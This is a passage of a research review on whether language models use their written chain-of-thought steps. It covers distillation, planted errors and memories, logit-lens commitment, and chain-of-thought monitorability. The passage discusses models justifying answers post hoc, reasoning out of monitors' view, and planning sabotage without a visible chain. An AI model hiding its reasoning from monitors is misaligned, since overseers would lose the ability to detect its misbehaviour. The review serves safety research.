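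Their experiment on shortcuts is less convincing. It used problems of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, in arithmetic modulo 38, and singled out those where c is 0, 2 or 19, because these values make an answer of 0 more likely. The networks seemed to skip more on these problems. But even a network that always used its written step would often appear to ignore it here, because replacing d often doesn't change the answer. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, and if c is 19, half of the possible replacements for d leave the answer unchanged.

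#### What a three-layer network can show

These experiments show that imitation can produce skipping without any reward. It doesn't always do so, since the networks trained on clean chains used their steps. The networks learned to skip when the written step didn't lead to the answer in a large enough share of examples and working directly from the question was more accurate than using the step.

A five-layer network also moved to skipping, but much faster, between 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, and it spent little time in the mixed mode. When Wang and colleagues made the task harder by raising the modulus to 113, the separate phases reappeared.

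We can infer little about large models from the threshold itself. A real chain of thought may contain hundreds of steps, and a model often can't compute the answer without them, so it may be unable to skip them however noisy the training text is. Mistakes in real solutions are not random numbers, and many are followed by an explicit correction, which an eleven-token chain has no room for. A large model also begins SFT with much knowledge from pre-training, which gives it a way to reach the answer that these networks lacked.

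Nor can the experiments show that imitation is worse than RLVR, since an outcome reward also favors the more accurate method.

### Larger students and the form of reasoning

Studies of larger models show more directly that student models can learn to write out reasoning without learning to use it. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) distilled reasoning into smaller models, then compared whether each reasoning chain was correct with whether its answer was correct. If the answer depends on the chain, correct chains should lead to correct answers more often than incorrect chains do.

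Bhambri and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between whether a chain was correct and whether its answer was right. According to the project page, correct chains led to right answers only 28 percent of the time. On bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories, about 72 percent of correct chains ended in a wrong answer. The statistic for independence was 0.34 in one test and 2.93 in the other, both below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers say this confirms that the two are independent, but a non-significant result can also mean the test missed a weak relationship, and 2.93 is not far below the cut-off.

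The students often wrote correct steps but gave a wrong answer. Skipping is usually described differently, as giving the right answer without using the written steps. Both can happen if the answer does not depend on the steps.

Distillation can also raise accuracy while making the steps worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a medical model before and after it was trained to imitate a stronger teacher. The researchers sorted its steps by role, such as proposing a diagnosis, ruling out an option or stating a fact, and used a judge model to find factual errors. After distillation, the model answered more questions correctly, but comparable steps contained more errors. The number of steps per chain hardly changed, so longer chains can't explain the increase. The gap in errors also remained large when the judge wasn't given the right answer.

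Not all of those errors are signs of skipping. The researchers point out that a false statement may concern an option that was wrong anyway, or that a later step may correct the error. Some of the accuracy may also come from taking a majority vote over several chains, which can produce the right answer even if individual chains are poor. Telling these cases apart from answers that never depended on the chain would require a damaged-step test.

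The worked solutions need not be correct to help. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on chains written by other models, all of which ended in wrong answers. This training still improved the students' scores in mathematics and programming, often by more than training on correct human-written solutions did. The paper found that many of the wrong chains contained correct steps the students could reuse. The chains were also closer to what the students would have written themselves, which made them easier to learn from. The gains are therefore not strong evidence that students learn only the form, but they do show that a rise in accuracy after SFT is poor evidence that a student has learned to follow valid reasoning.

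#### Learning to predict a correction

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether imitation can teach a model to repair its mistakes. The researchers used self-distillation, in which the teacher is a version of the student that can also see the solution. They gave this teacher chains containing an error, had it write corrections, and kept those a checker accepted. They then replaced 25, 50 or 100 percent of the ordinary training updates with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the corrections.

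The more corrections a student was trained on, the better it predicted corrections for problems outside its training set. But when the students had to continue from an error by themselves, all three versions trained on corrections solved fewer problems than the version trained without them. So a student can assign a higher probability to a written correction and still fail to produce one when it is needed.

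This was a small pilot, with only 25 held-out questions for the four-billion-parameter model, 20 for the eight-billion-parameter one, and 48 training updates. More training might have closed the gap. But if the same thing happens in distillation, a student model may learn to write "wait" and "let me check" without learning when its work needs checking.

### Memory against reasoning

A large model can also skip its steps by remembering the answer. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) interfered separately with what a model writes and what it remembers to see which determined its answer. They mainly used multiple-choice questions on school science, graduate-level science and a wide range of academic subjects, and tested each model only on questions it had originally answered correctly.

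The experiment interfered with the reasoning by adding a false cue, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", to the model's own chain. The model then continued from there. The reasoning perturbation success rate (R-PSR) is the share of questions on which the model switched to the suggested answer.

To interfere with memory, they fine-tuned the model to give a particular wrong answer to each question without reasoning, then let it reason as usual. The retrieval perturbation success rate (T-PSR) is the share of questions on which it then gave that wrong answer.

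Both methods worked on every model at least some of the time. When the cue and the planted memory pointed to the same wrong answer, the two together succeeded more often than either did alone. When they pointed to different answers, the models gave the cue's answer on some questions and the planted memory's answer on others. This is good evidence that a model can draw on its chain and its memory at once, as the mixed mode in small networks suggests.

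Writing a chain seems to weaken the planted memory. Without a chain, the fine-tuned model gave the planted answer to between 87.5 and 97.5 percent of questions, depending on the subject. In a separate test with 400 free-form questions, four models reasoned first and gave the planted answer between 9.5 and 32 percent of the time. The two tests used different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but even the distilled models didn't simply recite what they had memorized.

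#### Distilled models and the others

Wang, Li and colleagues compared five R1-Distill models with Qwen3 and Phi-4 reasoning models, which they classify as trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled models gave the planted answer more often, and the false cue changed their answers more often. On the free-form questions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the planted answer 32.0 percent of the time and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 29.2 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.5 percent for Phi-4-mini. The false cue changed the two distilled models' answers 56.3 and 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 17.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and 35.2 percent for Phi-4-mini.

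The researchers conclude that distilled models rely more on memory, while reinforcement learning encourages a model to reason. The comparison can't establish this by itself because the two groups don't cleanly separate imitation from reinforcement learning. Qwen's developers trained the smaller Qwen3 models largely by distillation.

The results for the false cue also don't fit well with skipping. A model that ignored its written reasoning should also ignore a cue planted there, but the distilled models followed it more often. Wang, Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have low confidence in their own reasoning. That may be right, but a model with low confidence in its reasoning may still use it.

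#### Arguing for a planted answer

The researchers also measured the post-hoc explanation rate, which is the share of all questions on which the model's chain reached the planted answer and the model gave it as its final answer. This rate was considerably higher for the distilled models.

When asked where in the cell the Krebs cycle takes place, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B originally gave the correct answer, the mitochondrial matrix. After the researchers planted "intermembrane space", the model wrote a long chain that considered both locations, claimed that most of the cycle's steps happen in the intermembrane space, and chose that answer.

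The fine-tuning may have taught the model something false about the Krebs cycle. The model could then have written this error as a step in the chain and based its answer on it. Or it may have reached its answer first and written the chain to justify it. The post-hoc explanation rate counts both cases.

In one further test, Wang, Li and colleagues stopped the chains after each step and measured how strongly the model favored each answer. In the example chains where memory determined the final answer, the model favored the planted answer throughout. In those where reasoning determined it, the model's preference for the planted answer started strong and weakened as the chain went on. The first pattern, early commitment, makes it more likely that the chain merely justified the answer.

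They also looked for attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, whose activity predicted which source would determine the answer. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they replaced the activity of the most predictive 5 percent of heads with activity from the model before the false answers were planted. This restored the original answer in 87.2 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent for randomly chosen heads. A small part of the network therefore strongly influences whether the model gives the planted answer. The test does not show whether that influence acts through the written steps.

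#### Training the same model further

The study's best evidence comes from two distilled models that the researchers trained further on mathematics and logic questions. They trained one version of each model with SFT on correct answers without reasoning, and another with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model followed the cue or gave the planted answer when the two conflicted.

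| Model | Further training | Followed the cue | Gave the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 37.8 | 38.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT on answers | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GRPO | 25.9 | 26.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 76.2 | 5.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT on answers | 73.5 | 7.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 35.6 | 23.1 |

For the Llama model, GRPO reduced both rates, as the imitation view predicts. For the Qwen model, GRPO more than halved the influence of the cue, but the model gave the planted answer almost four times as often. Part of this increase may be automatic, because when the model stops following the cue on a question, it can give the planted answer instead. Even so, reinforcement learning did not consistently reduce the influence of memory. The SFT version does not test the imitation of reasoning, because its training examples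 contained no reasoning. The researchers also propose a method that makes a model forget memorized answers during reinforcement learning.

### Errors planted in grade-school mathematics

The most direct comparison of teachers and students is by Ayush Anand (2026), who inserted false arithmetic into models' reasoning as they solved grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and the students were distilled Qwen and Llama models.

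The teachers noticed and recovered from the planted errors up to 90.2 percent of the time. The students often carried on past the error and still gave the right answer, a behavior called silent correction. This happened in 47.8 percent of cases for a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters and 44.8 percent for a Llama student with 70 billion. Within each model family, the rate rose with student size.

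If the classification of recoveries is sound, this is the strongest evidence for the imitation view. Both groups often reach the right answer, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them, but only the teachers' chains show how a wrong number was corrected. The students' training examples include these written corrections, but a student may learn to reach the same answers without learning to make the corrections.

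#### An answer the model can almost see

Anand also examined the students with the logit lens. In the larger ones, the right answer was already among the ten most probable tokens 94.1 percent of the time before the model began to reason, but without the chain, accuracy fell to 33.9 percent. He also tested meaningless filler text and concludes that the students use the chain as a "dummy scratchpad" that gives them more computation, and that its content hardly matters.

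The first number is weaker evidence than it seems, because answers to grade-school problems are often small whole numbers, and a list of ten candidates can include the right one even if the model hasn't worked it out. The fall to 33.9 percent shows that most of the right answers required something that happened while the model was writing. That could have been extra computation, as Anand argues, or the written steps. Lanham and colleagues found that dots could not replace a written chain of thought in an older model, but that model had not been trained to reason at length.

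The comparison with the teachers also has weaknesses. R1 had two rounds of SFT, so it wasn't trained by reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI doesn't let outside users see or edit o3-mini's raw reasoning, so Anand can't have planted errors there in the same way as in an open-weight student. A model may point out an error more readily when it treats the error as someone else's work. The teachers are also far more capable than most of the students, which could affect how they handle errors regardless of their training.

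Anand's finding about size seems to contradict Wang, Li and colleagues, who found that larger models were harder to mislead and less likely to justify a planted answer. Much of the conflict comes from how the two studies count the same behavior. Wang, Li and colleagues treat a larger model that ignores a false cue after a finished chain as confident in its reasoning, while Anand treats a larger student that ignores a false number in the middle of a calculation as unfaithful. A model that is good at finding the answer despite bad text would therefore do well on Wang, Li and colleagues' test and badly on Anand's.

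#### What students inherit from their teachers

Student models can inherit how their teacher handles errors, even when the examples they learn from contain no mistakes. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them misleading reasoning to continue from. It also trained students on examples from different teachers to isolate the teacher's effect. When a teacher recovered poorly from misleading text, its students did too, although their training examples were correct. Filtering the examples for right answers therefore can't remove this weakness.

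This kind of fragility is error propagation rather than skipping. These students relied too much on misleading reasoning, whereas Anand's relied too little on a damaged chain, so imitation can push a student in either direction. In *RFEval*, SFT alone left one model about as faithful as its base version and made another slightly less faithful, which is also hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency for imitation to cause skipping.

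### When the student writes and the teacher grades

A newer method, on-policy distillation, removes one of the problems with imitation. The student writes its own response, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's at every point. The student is therefore trained on the kind of text it will produce, including its own mistakes.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, found that this does not guarantee that a student uses the evidence it is given. They used a 30-billion-parameter teacher to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 student to answer questions about scientific papers. For each test question, they changed one crucial fact in the paper so that the paper supported a different answer, and updated any other passages that mentioned that fact.

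"Evidence bypass" means that a model answers correctly from the original paper and gives the same answer after the change. The table shows percentages for QASPER, a set of questions about research on language processing.

| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, changed paper | Evidence bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| SFT on answers | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| SFT on reasoning with correct answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
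| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

Each method improved accuracy on the original papers and made the student less responsive to the changed ones. SFT on reasoning increased bypass more than SFT on answers did. The bypass rates are not perfectly comparable, because each model is scored only on the questions it first answered correctly. But accuracy on the changed papers, which was measured on the same questions for every model, got worse in the same order.

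Distillation increased bypass most on questions where the student already strongly favored the original answer. Xu and colleagues measured this preference before distillation, without giving the student the written steps. Bypass rose by about 5 percentage points on the questions with the weakest preferences and about 20 points on those with the strongest. This fits the idea that training strengthens whatever way of reaching the answer the student already has.

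Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. If each question comes with only one paper, a student that reads the paper and one that remembers the answer can behave identically, so they paired each question with two papers that support different answers and added a loss term that favors the answer each paper supports. Bypass fell from 35.8 to 25.9 percent, while accuracy on the original papers fell by only half a point. Showing the teacher the crucial passage during ordinary on-policy distillation reduced bypass further, to 14.8 percent, but this requires someone to mark the passage first.

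These tests examine how a student uses documents, so they are indirect evidence about whether it skips its written steps. A student that ignores a document may still follow its own chain closely if the chain starts from a remembered fact. The remedy may carry over to skipping, though. If two training chains share a question but lead to different answers, the student cannot match both by answering from the question alone.

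Fine-tuning on ordinary answers can have a more visible effect, known as reasoning-trace collapse. Developers often adapt a reasoning model to a new task using questions and answers without a chain of thought. In four open-weight reasoning models, this kind of SFT quickly reduced the share of responses with a complete chain. The models omitted the chain, left it empty or broke it off, but still gave plausible answers. This differs from skipping steps that the model has written down, because the missing steps are visibly absent from the response. A developer who checks only the answers could easily miss the collapse, since in several cases accuracy remained high when a complete chain did appear. Excluding selected tokens from the loss prevented much of the collapse without any new reasoning examples from a teacher.

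## The view that task difficulty and model ability matter more

Some researchers think skipping depends on how hard a task is for the model, rather than on whether the model learned from rewards or from examples. On this view, a model skips the steps it could do without writing them down, so it should skip more on easy tasks than on hard ones, and more on any given task as it gets better at that task.

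An outcome reward favors skipping only when the model's direct answers are more accurate than those it works out from its steps. Wang and colleagues' small networks, which learned only by imitation, began to skip under almost the same condition. If both methods reinforce whichever way of answering is more accurate, the model's ability to answer without its steps may matter more than the developer's choice of method.

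Some results from the earlier tests also fit this view. On questions that mostly require recall, R1's hidden states revealed its answer long before its text did, but on graduate-level science questions both revealed it at about the same pace. Yu and colleagues' model learned some puzzles just as well when it had to answer immediately.

But a model that doesn't need a step may still use it, as Wang and colleagues' networks did when their training examples contained no errors. The view therefore needs evidence that models actually ignore their steps on easy tasks and follow them on hard ones.

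### Altering one step on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu tested this with GSM8K's word problems, MMLU's multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks such as working out the order of several objects or tracking who holds which ball after a series of swaps. They kept the 7,691 questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT answered correctly in at least three steps.

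They then altered one step in each chain, cut the chain there, and had Gemma continue. In one of their examples, the original step is 5 + 3 = 8 apples, and the altered step is 5 + 7 = 12. Gemma can continue with 8 without mentioning the error (silent recovery), point out that the number in the problem is 3 (open recovery), or continue with 12 and get the wrong answer (error propagation). Error propagation is the most reliable to count, because the split between silent and open recovery depends heavily on how the judge model is instructed.

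The table gives Gemma's original accuracy and the percentage of continuations in which it followed the error.

| Questions | Accuracy | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The harder the questions were for Gemma, the more often the written step determined its answer. The automatic labels showed error propagation in 44 percent of continuations from BIG-Bench Hard, but that figure is probably too high because the program misread some answers that were words or letters. Two people labeled a random sample of 60 continuations and found error propagation in 24 percent of those from BIG-Bench Hard, 15 percent of those from MMLU and none from GSM8K, which is the same order as the automatic labels gave.

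#### Difficulty or the kind of error

The three sets of questions also contained different kinds of errors. In GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or an operation. In the other two sets, they inserted false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option is correct. Wrong numbers might affect Gemma less than false claims do. To check, they inserted false claims in GSM8K and changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often Gemma followed each kind of error, in percent.

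| Planted error | GSM8K | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False claim in words | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Gemma followed both kinds of error more often on the harder task. The size of the error made little difference. On hard arithmetic, Gemma followed errors that added 1 to a number slightly more often than errors that more than doubled it.

On the harder task, though, changed numbers misled Gemma more than three times as often as false claims did. Jia and Mu explain that a changed number corrupts the calculation only if the task is arithmetic. In two other tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, changed numbers misled Gemma slightly less often than false claims did.

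They then fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations, using task difficulty and the kind of error to predict whether Gemma would follow the error. Deviance measures how badly the predictions fit the outcomes, so a factor explains more if adding it reduces deviance more. Difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained deviance, the kind of error for 0.8 percent, and their interaction for 0.4 percent. When they entered difficulty before the kind of error, difficulty's share was 96.7 percent.

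Difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of what the regression explains, but the published rates imply that the regression explains only about 11 percent of the total deviance. Whether Gemma follows a particular error therefore depends mostly on other things, such as the individual question or step.

The regression also treats hard arithmetic as the highest of four difficulty levels, and every continuation at that level has a changed number. Part of the increase attributed to difficulty could therefore come from the kind of error. This probably doesn't matter much, because difficulty still accounts for 97.1 percent when hard arithmetic is grouped with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard.

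A comparison within MMLU avoids most of these problems, because its subjects share a format and received the same kinds of error. Gemma answered 93 percent of high-school psychology questions correctly and followed 7.5 percent of the errors. In conceptual physics, it answered 68 percent correctly and followed 27.0 percent of the errors. In college mathematics, it answered 36 percent correctly and followed 52.2 percent of the errors. The subjects may differ in other ways, such as how much text about them Gemma saw in training, but the pattern is hard to explain unless task difficulty plays a part.

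#### What happens with other models

If ability matters, a weaker model should follow errors more often on the same questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed more errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fits this prediction less well. The table gives accuracy first, then the percentage of continuations that followed the error.

| Questions | Gemma | Llama | R1-Distill |
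|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 / 3.9 | 55.3 / 12.4 | 38.5 / 5.1 |
| MMLU | 74.8 / 22.3 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 / 40.9 | 40.1 / 65.5 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

Accuracy alone doesn't predict how often a model follows an error. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard were about equally accurate, but Gemma followed errors more than three times as often. One possible reason is that a short word problem is easy to work out again from the question, even for a model that often gets such problems wrong.

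The distilled model is stronger evidence against this view. It was less accurate than Llama on BIG-Bench Hard but followed errors only about a quarter as often. If difficulty for the model were the main cause, the distilled model should have followed more errors than Llama did. Its training seems to have made it less dependent on the altered steps, or better at correcting them.

Two features of the experiment make this comparison less certain. Jia and Mu altered the worked solution that the distilled model writes after its long draft, so the model may have been able to get the answer from the draft. They also always took the model's most probable next token, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 38.5 percent, compared with about 85 percent in public benchmarks. The questions may therefore have been easier for the model than its measured accuracy suggests. Jia and Mu conclude that both difficulty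 and training affect how much the written steps matter.

They also haven't tested models with 70 billion parameters or more. The comparison of Gemma with Llama supports the idea that better models skip more, but the two models come from different developers and differ in more than ability, so something else may explain the result.

#### Reading the behavior without controlling it

Jia and Mu also trained probes on Gemma's hidden states. The best one predicted with 86.2 percent accuracy whether Gemma would follow an error. They then tried to make Gemma follow errors it had ignored by adding a direction from a different, simpler probe at an earlier layer to the hidden states. This failed in all 726 attempts. A combination of eight directions made Gemma stop following the error in about a quarter of 57 cases, but it barely affected cases where Gemma had already ignored the error.

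Zhao and colleagues had far more success with a similar experiment on a distilled model solving competition problems, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. One explanation that fits the difficulty view is that pushing a model toward a wrong step has little effect when the problem is easy for it, because it can still work out the answer after someone changes its hidden state.

These results make it hard to decide when to trust a chain. On easy tasks, the written steps may not affect the answer. On hard tasks they do, but Jia and Mu point out that a model may act on a wrong step before a monitor can intervene. That delay isn't a problem for a person who reads the whole chain before using the answer.

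### When the answer appears inside the model

Altering a step in the written reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares when the answer becomes available inside the model with when it appears in the written reasoning. The study tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, general knowledge and science.

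After each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability pₜ of the correct answer from the hidden state. They count the model as committed if pₜ is above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. If cₜ is 1 when the model is committed and 0 otherwise, and wₜ is 1 when the text has stated the answer and 0 otherwise, then for a chain of T steps

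agreement = (number of steps where cₜ = wₜ) / T.

Suppose a chain has five steps, and the answer appears in the logit lens from step 2 onward but in the text only at step 5. The two match at step 1, where neither has the answer, and at step 5, where both do, so agreement is 2/5, or 40 percent. Agreement would also be 40 percent if the answer appeared in the text from step 2 onward and in the lens only at step 5. A low score therefore shows that the lens and the text often differ, but not that the model computed the answer before writing it.

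Average agreement was 61.9 percent, but it varied widely between tasks. It was 91.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems with explicit rules, and 4.4 percent for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, which requires planning a route through a network of facts. Li, Yang and colleagues found no significant difference among their four main models. This supports the idea that the task matters more than the model, at least for timing.

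Their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, are a reason for caution. Agreement was 89.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 19.3 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 89.7 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. Ability can't easily explain such a large drop and recovery within one model family. Differences in how the models format their answers, or in how well the lens reads them, seem more likely explanations.

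#### Steps written after the answer

Li, Yang and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, which they call confabulated steps, made up 58.0 percent of 168,302 detections. In these steps, the model has settled on its answer but keeps writing text that looks like deliberation. If this classification is right, most mismatches occur after the model has committed early to an answer.

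But the detector doesn't test for that. It flags a step if the text and the hidden state disagree and the probability of the answer has changed by less than 0.02 since the previous step. If the text has already stated the right answer but the lens gives it a probability of 0.05 and then 0.06, the detector flags the step, even though the model hasn't committed to the answer by the study's own threshold. About 85 percent of the flagged steps were in chains where the lens didn't show the answer at least two steps before the text did. So 58 percent is not a good estimate of how much a model writes after it has settled on an answer.

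Two experiments give better evidence that the steps flagged only by this detector contribute little. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, and cutting chains short there gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at random steps. The flagged steps may have been unnecessary because the model had already reached an answer internally or because the earlier text contained it.

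#### Qwen2.5 models and their distilled counterparts

To see what training changes, Li, Yang and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with R1-Distill models built on the same architecture. The table gives average agreement in percent.

| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 72.4 | 71.9 |
| 14 billion | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| 32 billion | 66.3 | 55.7 |

There is no consistent effect. Even the drop in the largest pair comes almost entirely from MMLU-Pro, where agreement was erratic. Without that benchmark, the difference is only 1.2 points.

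The kinds of mismatch changed more, at least in the largest pair. The share of confabulated steps fell from 57.6 to 37.4 percent, while the share of contradictory states, in which the hidden state and the text disagree with high confidence, rose from 7.1 to 28.9 percent. In the 14-billion-parameter pair, the average number of mismatches per problem fell from 24.2 to 14.7. Little changed in the smallest pair. A monitor built for one kind of mismatch might therefore miss many mismatches in a model trained differently, even if the overall level of agreement is similar.

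This comparison is evidence that training can matter less than the task, since differences between benchmarks were much larger than most differences between paired models. But it tests only one kind of training. Li, Yang and colleagues describe the distilled models as the product of a process that mixes reinforcement learning with imitation, but DeepSeek trained these models only by SFT on R1's text. The ordinary Qwen2.5 models also had their own instruction training, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when developers add RLVR to a model and change nothing else.

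#### A result that points the other way

One finding seems to contradict the difficulty view. Li, Yang and colleagues measured how much writing a chain improved accuracy on each benchmark for five of the models. Agreement tended to be lower where the chain helped more (correlation −0.42). We would expect the opposite if models settle early mainly on problems they can solve without writing.

Nearly all of this correlation comes from ProsQA. When ProsQA is excluded, the correlation is 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. On ProsQA, the models almost never answered correctly without a chain and were right more than 94 percent of the time with one. Agreement was still very low.

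These facts are compatible if the model needs its first few steps to find a route through the network, but computes where the route ends well before it writes the answer. It would then depend on part of its chain and also commit early. ProsQA therefore suggests that early commitment is not a reliable sign that a model could have done without the chain.

### Frontier models and unwritten reasoning

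If models skip more of their written steps as they become more capable, the most capable models should be able to skip the most. Researchers can measure how much a model is able to skip by making it answer without a chain of thought and seeing how hard a problem it can solve.

Pachocki and colleagues linked this ability to better pre-training, which takes place before either SFT or RLVR. Their measure was perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. For a text of T tokens, it is

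perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ).

If a model assigns a probability of 1/4 to every token that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Some changes to the model's architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought.

Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could both increase controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what to put in its chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues treat controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

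Earlier results on controllability were more reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rises somewhat with model size but falls quickly with more training after pre-training and with longer reasoning. The earlier and later findings may differ because they involve different models and kinds of training. Neither shows whether a model uses its steps, because a model can depend on its steps or ignore them whether or not it writes them as asked.

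The link with pre-training is more relevant to skipping. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity consistently brings more ability to work without a chain of thought. Architecture may also increase this ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes each token. Models with lower perplexity often differ in other ways too, so a correlation across models can't show how much of the improvement is due to perplexity itself.

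The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, has found a similar trend. Its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One of its tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing down any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems that earlier models could solve would take such a student about 6 minutes.

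OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. According to Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehavior than those of earlier models.

These findings are good evidence that the most capable models need written steps for fewer problems, but weaker evidence that they skip the steps they do write. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem in its hidden states might still rely on its chain when it writes one. To find out, researchers would have to alter steps in Astra's own chains, as Jia and Mu did with Gemma's.

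### When a task requires written reasoning

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that if models skip only the steps they can do without writing, their chains of thought should remain informative on harder tasks. It suggested treating the chain as a tool for long or complicated reasoning rather than as a model's account of itself. Planning sabotage, for example, may be complicated enough that a model would need to write out its reasoning.

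METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested this by changing Anthropic's experiments with hints. METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics questions that the model being tested had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model was very unlikely to guess them, and one that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

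Anthropic's clues, such as a remark that a professor favors option A, were simple enough for a model to take in without writing anything. METR wrote 131 clues that varied in difficulty. One was a record of a software change in which the answer was the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, the researchers measured how often the model could work out the clue's answer without a chain. They treated a clue as requiring a chain if the model's probability of success without one was 1 percent or less.

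They also used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the chain to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts a chain that shows every major step of the reasoning from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The chain fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the numbers, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

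Among 21,272 responses to clues that required a chain, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and those may have been labeling errors. The models did much worse on the strict standard, even with complex clues.

This is a strong result for detecting hidden reasoning. When a model needed to write in order to use the clue, the necessary steps nearly always appeared in its chain. But the test only checks for missing steps, so a chain that also contained many unnecessary ones would still pass.

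METR also asked OpenAI's o3 to judge from the question, the chain and the answer whether the model had used a clue, without showing o3 the clue. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the responses that had used one and 96.2 percent of those that hadn't. It did about as well with clues that the models could understand without a chain. A chain can therefore reveal that something is wrong even if it doesn't describe the reasoning behind the answer, for instance because it gives the answer to a very hard problem without deriving it.

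The experiment was somewhat artificial. The models usually ignored the clues, so the researchers wrote an unusual prompt that made the models use them, and kept only the clues that each model used reliably. METR acknowledges that such a prompt might also make a model more likely to mention a clue. The results still held under modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning.

Later evidence mostly supports the principle but narrows the range of tasks it covers. Gemma followed its written steps more often on harder questions, as expected if it needed them. But whether a task requires a chain depends on the model. A clue that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could only work out in writing may be easy for a model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing anything. As models become able to solve harder problems without a chain, the argument that dangerous plans are too complicated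 to make without one gets weaker.

Properties of a task other than its difficulty also matter. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models that reason in words with models that do some or all of their reasoning in hidden states. They tested how well monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint in mathematics and question answering. The monitors' success depended less on the form of the reasoning than on the task and how much of the model's internal state they could read.

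One relevant property of a task was whether the correct answer limits the reasoning that could support it. If the correct answer to a calculation is 23, few false derivations will reach it, but a model can find plausible arguments for many answers to an open question. Ferreira and colleagues tested only reliance on hints, so their results don't show which steps a model skips. They do suggest that monitors could still catch some outside influences on models that write less of their reasoning, if developers let the monitors read the models' hidden states.

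## Whether the studies compare like with like

Studies on both sides of the dispute over training use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Jia and Mu describe it as trained with reinforcement learning, while Wang, Li and colleagues use it as an example of distillation. Distillation is the correct label, because DeepSeek trained the model only by supervised fine-tuning on R1's text. Several conclusions in the dispute depend on how models' training is labelled. Others depend on what researchers count as skipping, or on which model they started training from.

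### What the R1-Distill models are evidence of

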